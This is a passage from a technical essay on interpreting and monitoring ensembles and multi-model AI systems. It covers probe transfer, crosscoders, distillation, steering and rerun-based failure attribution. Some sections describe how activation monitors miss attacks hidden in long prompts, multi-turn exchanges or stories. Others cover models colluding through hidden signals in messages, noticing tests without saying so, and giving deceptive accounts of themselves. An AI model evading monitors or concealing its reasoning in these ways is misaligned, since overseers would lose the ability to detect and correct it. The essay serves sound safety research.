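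The first two probes in the table use activations from just before the model answers to predict which of two answers is correct. The third predicts whether the final answer to a mathematics problem will be right, 128 tokens into the solution. The last column gives results for a source model chosen because its probe worked well on the models with labels other than the target.

| Dataset | Probe trained on the same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
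|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the fair comparison is how much of the excess over 0.5 a transferred probe keeps. For TruthfulQA with an average source, this is $0.225 / 0.391$, or about 58%. For MMLU, it is 99%. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% on average. Their four task averages range from that figure, for safety monitoring with chosen sources, to 99.1%, for predicting which answer a model will give. An average of 85% can therefore include a dataset on which probes lose much of the signal.

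The TruthfulQA loss came mainly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on its own activations did well, but probes transferred from all five other models performed near chance. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern in mathematics. Its own probes reached an AUROC of about 0.785, while transferred ones reached only 0.52 to 0.53. In both cases the property was decodable, but the transferred probes had the wrong decision rule. A low score from a transferred probe is therefore not evidence that a network lacks the information.

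Probes often transferred poorly to weak models. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion version, compared with 0.960 for a native probe, but transfer in the other direction was near chance. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, which matters more than AUROC to someone setting an alarm.

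Matching sizes isn't enough for an ordinary probe to transfer between networks. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations per layer, so a probe can be copied directly from one to the other. In one comparison, these copied probes performed at chance, while probes on relative representations transferred well.

### One dictionary for several models

A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to more than one network. Each network has its own encoder, which converts its activations into scores for a common list of features, and its own decoder, which converts the scores back into activations. For models A and B, feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i^A$ in A and another, $d_i^B$, in B. These two vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, but they share the index $i$ and, if training succeeds, a meaning.

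Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used crosscoders to look for differences between unrelated language models. The usual measure of whether a feature belongs to one model is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|},$$

which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for a feature found only in A. But standard training favors shared features, because one that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama, in a comparison with Qwen, had an average $R_i$ of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and set their decoder weights in the other model to zero.

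With this change they found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In tests on artificial data, the reserved features recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. Someone inspecting the hospital's networks would face the same trade-off. A standard crosscoder may obscure the fact that only one network encodes the portable machine, while one with reserved features may show differences that don't exist.

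Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models of about one billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Because the models split text differently, they first cut it into windows that end at the same place for every model, and recorded each model's activations at the end of each window. A window might cover "pneumonia", for example, whether a model reads it as one token or two. Model $m$ then encodes its activations $x_m$ as

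$$a_m = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_m (x_m - b_m) + c_m\bigr),$$

where the weights $W_m$ and the constants $b_m$ and $c_m$ all belong to that model. Next, the method keeps only the 128 features with the highest total score across the models, after scaling each model's scores to the same length so that none dominates. Finally, each model's decoder $D_m$ reconstructs its activations from the features that remain:

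$$\hat{x}_m = D_m\, a_m^{\text{kept}} + b_m$$

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four. This lets an inspector use the dictionary on one model without running the others. Training also penalizes errors when one model's scores pass through another model's decoder, which pushes each feature toward the same meaning in every model.

When each model selected its own features, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for four separate dictionaries. The next table gives the share of variance explained when one model's scores are used to reconstruct another's activations.

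| Reconstructed model | Scores from Qwen3 | Scores from Llama-3.2 | Scores from OLMo-2 | Scores from Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.8% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 73.8% | 78.5% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 73.8% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 82.5% |

Crossing from one model to another lost about five percentage points on average, and the result was better than the best stitching map for all twelve pairs. However, the reconstruction relied partly on the target model, the one whose activations were being reconstructed. The target was among the four models used to select the features, and the method used its scores to set the overall scale. Ognev and colleagues report that a fixed scale, which doesn't need the target model, loses a few more points.

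The models agreed less on their own. For a typical piece of text, all four selected the same feature in 59 of 128 cases. Automatic labeling produced a clear description for only 10.6% of feature-model pairs, although separate dictionaries did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%. The descriptions it did produce usually fitted the other models too.

The same feature can still function differently in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labeled feature responds to its concept in the input and how strongly it promotes that concept in the output. Between models, these scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, and they conclude that functional alignment is partial. An inspector can therefore use one label for a feature in several members, but has to measure its function separately in each one.

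A shared dictionary can also be extended to new models. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder, with their constants, for the new model. When they held out each of the four original models in turn, this method reached 97% to 98% of the performance of a separate dictionary. All of their models were small, though, and the training text was English educational material.

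### Do models learn similar representations anyway?

All three methods work better if the networks already organize information in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), computes the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each network and compares the two sets. Another, mutual nearest neighbors, finds the $k$ closest inputs to each input in each network and counts how many appear on both lists.

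*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can look similar because of how similarity is measured. The expected CKA score for two unrelated networks is above zero and grows with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. Many studies also report only the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs, so the best one will score well partly by luck.

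The correction by Gröger and colleagues shuffles the inputs of one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. It counts only similarity above the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend toward higher CKA scores in larger models mostly disappeared. The networks still agreed on which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not on the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, rather than on a common geometry.

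Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when applied to a maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

Agreement about neighbors may be coarse, too. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared an image model with a language model. Among 1,024 pairs of images and captions, the two models shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbors. Among 15 million pairs, which included much closer neighbors, they shared only 0.8%. For a photo of a car, the image model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.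 Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. This result is more relevant to most ensembles, since their members usually take the same kind of input.

High similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Their shared transformer design made them similar at the start, and training made them less similar.

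This dispute doesn't undermine the transfer results, because a probe needs the networks to share only the few relationships relevant to its task. But the dispute is a reason to test each transfer directly instead of relying on a similarity score. The choice of inputs also matters because, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out, two networks can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. If an inspector fits a map between the hospital's networks using scans of adults, the map's accuracy on scans of children is unknown.

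### Carrying a change back into the members

Common coordinates let an inspector describe several networks in the same terms, but the networks don't compute in those coordinates, and no later layer takes them as input. If the inspector deletes a feature from the shared dictionary, the system's output doesn't change until someone makes a matching change inside each member network.

For a shared dictionary, the matching change is to subtract the feature's contribution from each member's activations:

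$$x'_m = x_m - a_{m,i}\, d_i^{(m)}$$

Here $a_{m,i}$ is the score of feature $i$ in member $m$, and $d_i^{(m)}$ is the feature's decoder direction in that member. The inspector then runs the remaining layers of every member and applies the combining rule. Subtracting one feature is safer than replacing the activations with their reconstruction, because it preserves the fifth of the variance that the reconstruction doesn't explain.

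This test should select active features separately for each member. If it selects them jointly across all members, the change to member 1 depends on member 2's activations, which would connect two separate networks, just as deleting a single direction from the joint vector did.

Researchers have transferred changes between models mainly with *steering vectors*, which they add to a model's activations to shift its behavior. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix $A$ that maps one model's vectors to another's, using the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens. To apply the first model's steering vector $v$ in the second model, they change the second model's activations from $h$ to $h + \alpha A v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fit matches vectors token by token, so the method suits models with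 a common vocabulary, and Lee, Weber and colleagues tested it on models from the same family.

Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a steering vector between model families, from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to the vector, then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, weighted by closeness. After translation, a vector that made Llama flatter the user had a very similar effect on Qwen. However, when Chen and colleagues moved vectors from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model to change the language of a response, the vectors transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. In SharedSAE, features that detect particular tokens never worked for steering.

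Relative representations have no decoder. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations has 131,072 numbers for each position in the text. 300 angles can't determine that many numbers, so a change in the angles doesn't correspond to a unique change in the activations. The method can transfer a monitor, but to test whether a member uses what the monitor detects, an inspector has to work in that member's own coordinates.

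### Averaging the weights

Instead of adding a common description, one could merge the members into one network by averaging their weights. This requires matching architectures, and even then it can fail completely. The toy network has hidden weights $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and output weights $(2, 1)$. In the copy with swapped units, the hidden weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and the output weights are $(1, 2)$. The average has hidden weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and output weights $(1.5, 1.5)$, so it computes

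$$F = 3\max(0, x_1).$$

Both original networks output 5 for the input $(2, 1)$, but the merged network outputs 6, and the second input no longer has any effect. Matching the units before merging would fix this example, because the two networks compute the same function.

Even if the hidden units of separate networks have been matched, averaging the weights won't reproduce the average output when the networks have learned different things. Suppose two networks have one hidden unit each, and the units already match. For positive inputs, the first network has weights of 1 and 1 and computes $1 \times 1x = x$, while the second has weights of 3 and 3 and computes $3 \times 3x = 9x$. Their average output is $5x$, but averaging the weights gives $2 \times 2x = 4x$. Averaging weights approximates averaging outputs only when the networks' weights are close, as they may be after brief fine-tuning from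 the same base model.

Petrov, Malik and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs* that averaging weights makes sense only within one *local minimum*, a region of nearby solutions that training has settled into. Networks trained from different random weights generally end up in different minima. Petrov and colleagues tested averaging on networks that outline the pancreas in CT scans, combining successive versions of each network from continued training. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1%, and the averaged networks had the same occasional severe failures as the originals.

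### Training one network to imitate the ensemble

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights because it copies outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the best-known version, building on earlier work by Caruana and collaborators. The ensemble, or *teacher*, processes a set of inputs, and a single *student* network $q$ learns to reproduce its average probabilities $\bar p$ by minimizing

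$$-\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x).$$

For the hospital scan, the loss is lowest when the student outputs the target, a 0.40 probability of pneumonia. So even a student that matches the target exactly loses the information that one network's prediction differed from the others.

In practice, students also fall short of the average. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, found that ordinary distillation transfers little of the members' diversity, especially if the members make almost no errors on the training data, because the student then sees few disagreements to learn from. To address this, they altered the training inputs until the members disagreed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, report that existing methods still have difficulty preserving an ensemble's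 uncertainty, partly because smaller networks vary less.

Some of the strongest recent results come from genomics. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) distilled ensembles of ten networks that predict the regulatory activity of DNA sequences. Each student had the same architecture as one teacher and learned to predict both the mean and the spread of the teachers' outputs. For the hospital scan, these targets would be 0.40 and 0.21, compared with 0.40 and 0 if every network had output 0.40. The student would learn that the networks disagreed, but not which one caused the disagreement.

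The students predicted better than networks trained in the usual way, and their estimates of the spread correlated strongly with the actual spread. On fly DNA, a student trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. But students stopped improving at about five teachers, while the ensembles improved up to about ten, so the gap between them widened.

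AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of genetic variants, uses distillation on a larger scale. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, trained one student on the outputs of several teachers, including outputs for artificially mutated DNA. The student matched or beat the best outside models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. It scores a variant in under a second on one graphics processor, without running every teacher.

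The result was less favorable in medical imaging. Petrov and colleagues trained ensembles of up to 16 networks to outline organs in CT scans. On about 12% of the test images, at least one network failed badly, meaning its outline ranked among the worst 5% for that organ on at least one of four measures. The ensembles avoided such failures on 68% to 100% of these images, depending on the measure.

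Petrov and colleagues then trained student networks for three organs on the average of ten networks' outlines and the radiologist's outline. The students were less accurate than ordinary networks on the pancreas and large intestine and more accurate only on the uterus. On each image, the worst student was typically about as bad as the worst ordinary network, so distillation hadn't passed on the ensemble's protection against severe errors. They suggest that the teachers' outlines of difficult organs were partly wrong, which made them poor training targets.

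The genomic studies mostly report average performance, and a student can do well on average while still failing on rare inputs. Petrov and colleagues looked specifically for those failures, which makes their result more relevant to a hospital that runs three networks to keep any one of them from causing a serious mistake alone.

### Does explaining the student explain the ensemble?

A student network trained to imitate the ensemble has ordinary layers, so every tool for single networks applies to it. How much we can learn about the ensemble from the results depends on the tool.

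If the student's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the ensemble's on every masked version of the input, its Shapley values are within $2\varepsilon$ of the ensemble's, because each value is an average of differences between two outputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a patch that scores 0.15 in the student must score between 0.11 and 0.19 in the ensemble. But this requires close agreement on masked scans, which may look nothing like the scans used for distillation.

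Close outputs do not guarantee close gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the attribution maps directly. In every task they tested, the students' maps were closer to the average of the teachers' maps than ordinary single networks' maps were. The students' maps were also more consistent with one another than the ordinary networks' maps were. For an ensemble that averages its outputs, the average of the members' signed maps is the ensemble's own attribution, so these results are direct evidence that a student can be a better guide to an ensemble than one of its members is. The student's map is still an approximation, and an inspector with access to the members can compute the ensemble's map exactly.

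Probes on the student reveal only what the student represents. In the earlier alarm example, two members each represented one fact about the scan, and only the threshold on their average combined the two facts. A student that imitates the alarm may well compute "portable and labeled" in a hidden layer. A probe would find that property, and deleting it might change the student's output, but no member of the original ensemble has a layer that computes it.

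If the hospital replaces its three networks with the student, this mismatch stops mattering, because the student then reads the scans. The hospital would gain a network with a shared layer, but it would have to check whether it had lost the protection that the ensemble gave it. If the three networks stay in use, the inspector should at least compare the student's diagnosis of the scan in question with theirs, because if the two differ, the student's explanation is for a diagnosis that the hospital's system never made.

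## What is lost when a system has no shared layer to inspect?

If the hospital keeps its three networks instead of replacing them with a student, its inspectors have to work without a shared layer. It is easy to overstate how much this limits them, because two other obstacles often occur alongside it. The combining rule may block gradients, or the developer may rent a member through an interface that gives no access to its weights, and each obstacle rules out different tools.

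| Obstacle | Tools lost | Tools that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No shared layer | One probe, steering vector, activation swap or circuit for the whole system | The same tools inside each member, gradients through an average, all model-agnostic methods |
| A vote, a router or text between members | Gradients that account for the system's whole output | Probes, steering and activation swaps inside each member, gradients up to each member's own output, all model-agnostic methods |
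| No access to a member's weights | Every tool that reads or changes that member's activations, and its gradients | Changing its input, reading its output, asking it questions, removing or replacing it |

Any of these obstacles can occur without the others. The hospital's averaged ensemble has no shared layer, but the hospital has the weights and gradients pass through the average. A system whose heads branch from a common trunk and then vote has a shared layer but no useful gradient of the verdict. A single rented language model has layers and gradients, but its customers can't use them. If the hospital replaced its three networks with one rented model to make inspection easier, the new system would have a shared layer, but the hospital couldn't read it.

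Customers who rent a model can still question it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. After each response, the monitor adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, which can be wrong. The method reads no activations, so a customer could put a similar question to a rented member of an ensemble.

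### One monitor for the whole system

A shared layer gives a developer a single place to attach a monitor. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues read one middle layer of one model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models in internal use, with activation probes as the first of several stages. If a product combines models from several companies, each company's probes cover only its own model.

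A developer with access to every member can train a probe on each and combine the scores, as in the collusion experiments. This takes more work than training a single probe. Whenever the developer replaces a member, they also have to train a new probe on the replacement and retest the alarm threshold for the combined score.

In some systems, one model reads all the other models' messages and writes the final answer. Its layers are the closest thing to a shared layer, because anything from the other models that affects the answer has to pass through them. A probe on those layers could detect a harmful plan spelled out in the messages, but it would miss a model's reasons for writing a message if they don't appear in the text.

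A single network with a probe on the right layer can still be poorly monitored. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result cut the miss rate to 3%, but this probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Sending a language model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors overall than using either one alone, although the error bars were wide.

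Newer tools have similar limits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. An ensemble therefore lacks a convenient place for a monitor, but monitoring a single network wouldn't provide a guarantee either.

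### Steering the members

When a researcher adds a steering vector to one layer of a single network, all later layers receive the change. In an ensemble, the change goes no further than the steered member's output, and the combining rule determines whether the ensemble's output changes too.

In the hospital example, suppose a steering vector raises the third network's estimate from 0.10 to 0.45. The average rises from 0.40 to 0.52, which changes the averaged diagnosis to pneumonia. In a majority vote, the same change has no effect, because the third network still votes no. If the members exchange text, the others may adopt the steered member's answer, or their replies may cause it to change that answer.

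To steer the whole ensemble, the researcher needs a separate vector for each member, because the members' coordinates differ. Usually this means collecting labeled examples and running them through every member. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests a way to get vectors without labels or training. In a transformer, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then steered with those neurons' vectors. In open-weight models, this worked about as well as trained methods. In an ensemble, the researcher would still have to find suitable neurons in every member.

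### Swapping activations

Activation patching, which copies activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another, doesn't need gradients, so researchers can use it even when the ensemble combines its members' outputs by voting. The activations have to be copied within a single member because different members use different coordinates. The researcher then runs that member's remaining layers and applies the combining rule again.

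Swapping in one member at a time can miss an effect, though. In the earlier alarm example, member 1 outputs 1 for a portable scan, member 2 outputs 1 for a scan with a label, and the alarm sounds if their average exceeds 0.75. Suppose the researcher runs the system on a scan with neither property and copies in activations from a scan with both:

| Activations copied into | Outputs | Average | Alarm |
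|---|---|---|---|
| Neither member | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| Member 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Member 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Both members | 1, 1 | 1 | yes |

If a single layer held both facts, swapping that layer once would set off the alarm. In the ensemble, the researcher has to try combinations of members. As with removing members, this takes little compute if they run in parallel, because five altered runs are enough to test all 31 possible groups in an ensemble of five. If the members exchange text, every group requires a new exchange.

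### Tracing a computation from input to output

*Circuit tracing* identifies which units or features pass information to which others, layer by layer, until they produce the output. In an ensemble that averages or votes, each member has its own circuit, and an explicit rule combines their outputs. Tracing still works, but it must be repeated for each member, and the members may reach the same answer in different ways. When members exchange text, one member's circuit ends at the probabilities of the tokens it writes, and a new circuit begins in the member that reads those tokens.

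Many interpretability tools are built for a single model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It averages rates of change over many positions in text to produce a linear map for each layer. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Because the lens requires a model's activations and gradients, each ensemble member needs its own lens, and a rented member, which exposes neither, can't have one.

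Text can make the results easier to compare. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An ensemble of five different models would need five such pairs, but all the descriptions would be in ordinary language, so an inspector could compare them without matching coordinates. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so each description needs separate confirmation.

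Circuit tracing is incomplete in single networks too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. Researchers who choose a single network over an ensemble can expect a better but still incomplete account of how it works.

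### Can explanations of the parts explain the whole?

Suppose a researcher had a good explanation of every member. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that this still wouldn't explain the failures of a system whose components plan, use software and pass results to one another. They give three reasons:

- **Different units:** A saliency map scores pixels, attention weights score tokens, and a log lists actions. No common scale shows whether a failure came from looking at the wrong part of an image or choosing the wrong tool.
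- **Delay:** A mistake in reading the input may distort the reasoning two steps later and the choice of tool two steps after that, then cause a visible failure at step seven. An explanation of any one step misses this sequence.
- **Overlapping work:** A system that serves many users at once produces thousands of explanations for its components, and the researcher has to work out which ones concern the failure.

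They conclude that you can't explain what such a system does by adding up the explanations of its components. That is too strong for the hospital's three networks. Their outputs of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, together with the averaging rule and the cutoff, fully account for the diagnosis of no pneumonia. Their attribution maps also have the same units and add up exactly.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that Shapley values can't divide credit among components, because a system without the component that reads the input can't work. That is a problem for a chain of components, but any subset of the hospital's networks can still give a diagnosis. Even in a chain, a researcher can replace a component's output instead of removing the component.

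The argument is much stronger for members that exchange text, because each member responds to messages that arise only in the exchange. An explanation based on tests of that member alone may not cover the inputs that matter. *Position: Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports several failures that depend on how models are connected. The order in which models speak can dramatically change the result, and early judgments can spread through a group whether or not they are correct.

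*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Its smallest example has three capabilities. One agent has the first, another has the second, and the two together unlock a forbidden third. Both agents pass an individual check because neither can reach the forbidden capability alone. The alarm that needs both members has the same structure. The proof shows that checking components individually can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't establish how often real systems fail this way.

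Engineers knew of this problem long before language models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, a field that studies accidents in which every component worked as specified. It applies the same reasoning to a large model that looks like a single component, because the model still interacts with its users, its inputs and other software. Those interactions remain when one network replaces an ensemble, even though the interactions between members are gone.

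### Reading, replacing and rerunning messages

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that groups of language models are complex but open to inspection, because they communicate in ordinary language. A researcher can read the messages, edit them and run the system again. If text is the only connection between members, the messages are a complete record of how they influenced one another, and a single network has no such record in words.

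*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that someone who only reads a transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what happened alongside it, and argues that the researcher should change the suspected cause and run the system again. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing one step, keeping everything before it and rerunning everything after it. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success, so trying more replacements can raise the number of responsible steps but never lower it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead draws new versions of a step from the same model and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts.

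Replacing one message at a time has the same weakness as swapping activations in one member at a time. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* with four copies of a small Qwen model. A planner gave work to two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their answers. Li and colleagues corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent, then restored the original messages and reran the last agent. The 24 problems fell into three equal groups. One message needed repair in the first group, both did in the second, and repairing either one was enough in the third.

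Restoring messages one at a time never found the repairs that required restoring two. Testing pairs as well found the correct repairs in all 24 problems and in 90 simulated ones. A language model that only read the log was right in a third of the problems and in none of those that required two repairs.

The search averaged only 10 model calls per problem because the system was small. Li and colleagues ran each test three times. Testing the unchanged run and each of the two messages alone took 9 calls. When both messages needed repair, they also tested the pair, which brought the total to 12. A log with 50 messages has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The method reduces these numbers by using a graph of which messages can influence which others, but it depends on that graph being accurate. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links in the simulated problems, the share of fully correct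 results fell from 100% to 55%. They also had the correct original of every corrupted message, which an investigator of a real failure usually lacks.

A rerun can also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test system in which software tools failed at random, then continued running copies of each one without changing anything. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

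Comparing reruns only with each other would have missed this error. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so the test doesn't show how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions about real agents. Exact reruns may be impossible with rented models, in which case the researcher has to run both versions many times and compare their failure rates. Reliably distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 30% one takes about 90 runs of each version.

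Even a perfect rerun tests only how a message affected the other members, not why a member wrote it. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that models' accounts of themselves can be deceptive and recommend checking them against other evidence. Text may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Messages can also carry hidden signals, as they did between the colluding blackjack players. Messages therefore work well for tracing influence between members, but they don't replace access to the members' activations.

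### What can a developer claim?

Suppose a developer wants to assure a regulator that an ensemble is free of some property X, such as an intention to deceive its users. The table lists claims the developer might make.

| Claim | Can evidence support it? | Evidence needed, or reason it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "We probed each member for X, and no probe raised an alarm on these inputs." | Yes | Activations from every member, each probe's miss rate on known cases of X, and inputs like those the member receives in use |
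| "No member represents X." | No | X may be in another layer, or in a form that the probe can't read |
| "The system does not represent X." | No | The same problem applies, and X may also arise when the members' outputs are combined |
| "Deleting what our probes found about X from every member barely changed the output." | Yes, for the tested inputs | Deletion until new probes fail, a comparison with random deletions, and a rerun of the whole system |
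| "This message caused this failure." | Yes, for this case | Reruns with the message replaced, a check that unedited reruns match the original, and tests of other messages in combination |
| "The system does Y in less than 1% of cases." | Yes, for cases like those tested | About 300 independent runs of the whole system without Y, for 95% confidence |

The alarm example shows how much the first claim differs from the third. If X is "portable and labeled", the developer could truthfully report that probes on both members failed to find X, even though the alarm sounds exactly when X is true.

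A probe on the joint vector wouldn't show whether the ensemble represents X, because the probe can combine the two facts itself even if the system never does. Before claiming that an ensemble doesn't represent X, the developer would have to define what representing X means for a system with no common layer. The developer can more easily test whether the output depends on X, for example by using pairs of inputs that differ only in X. This test doesn't require access to the weights, but it supports a claim only about the output and the kinds of input tested.

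For a single network, the claim "the network does not represent X" at least has a clear meaning, because there are layers where X could be found. But a failed probe can't prove the claim, so the developer can support little more than "we probed these layers for X and found nothing".

Developers can claim even less when some members are rented. If a developer can't access the internals of one of three members, it can say only that it probed two and tested the third through its outputs. The provider might run a probe on the third and share the results, but the developer would have to trust the provider's labels, threshold and test cases.

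Zhu and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence that the integrated system operates safely, instead of "checkbox compliance" in which each component passes its own test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact in a controlled environment over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. This affects the last claim in the table, because if Y typically appears only after ten rounds of messages, 300 single-round runs could all be free of it even if the system does Y in most long exchanges.
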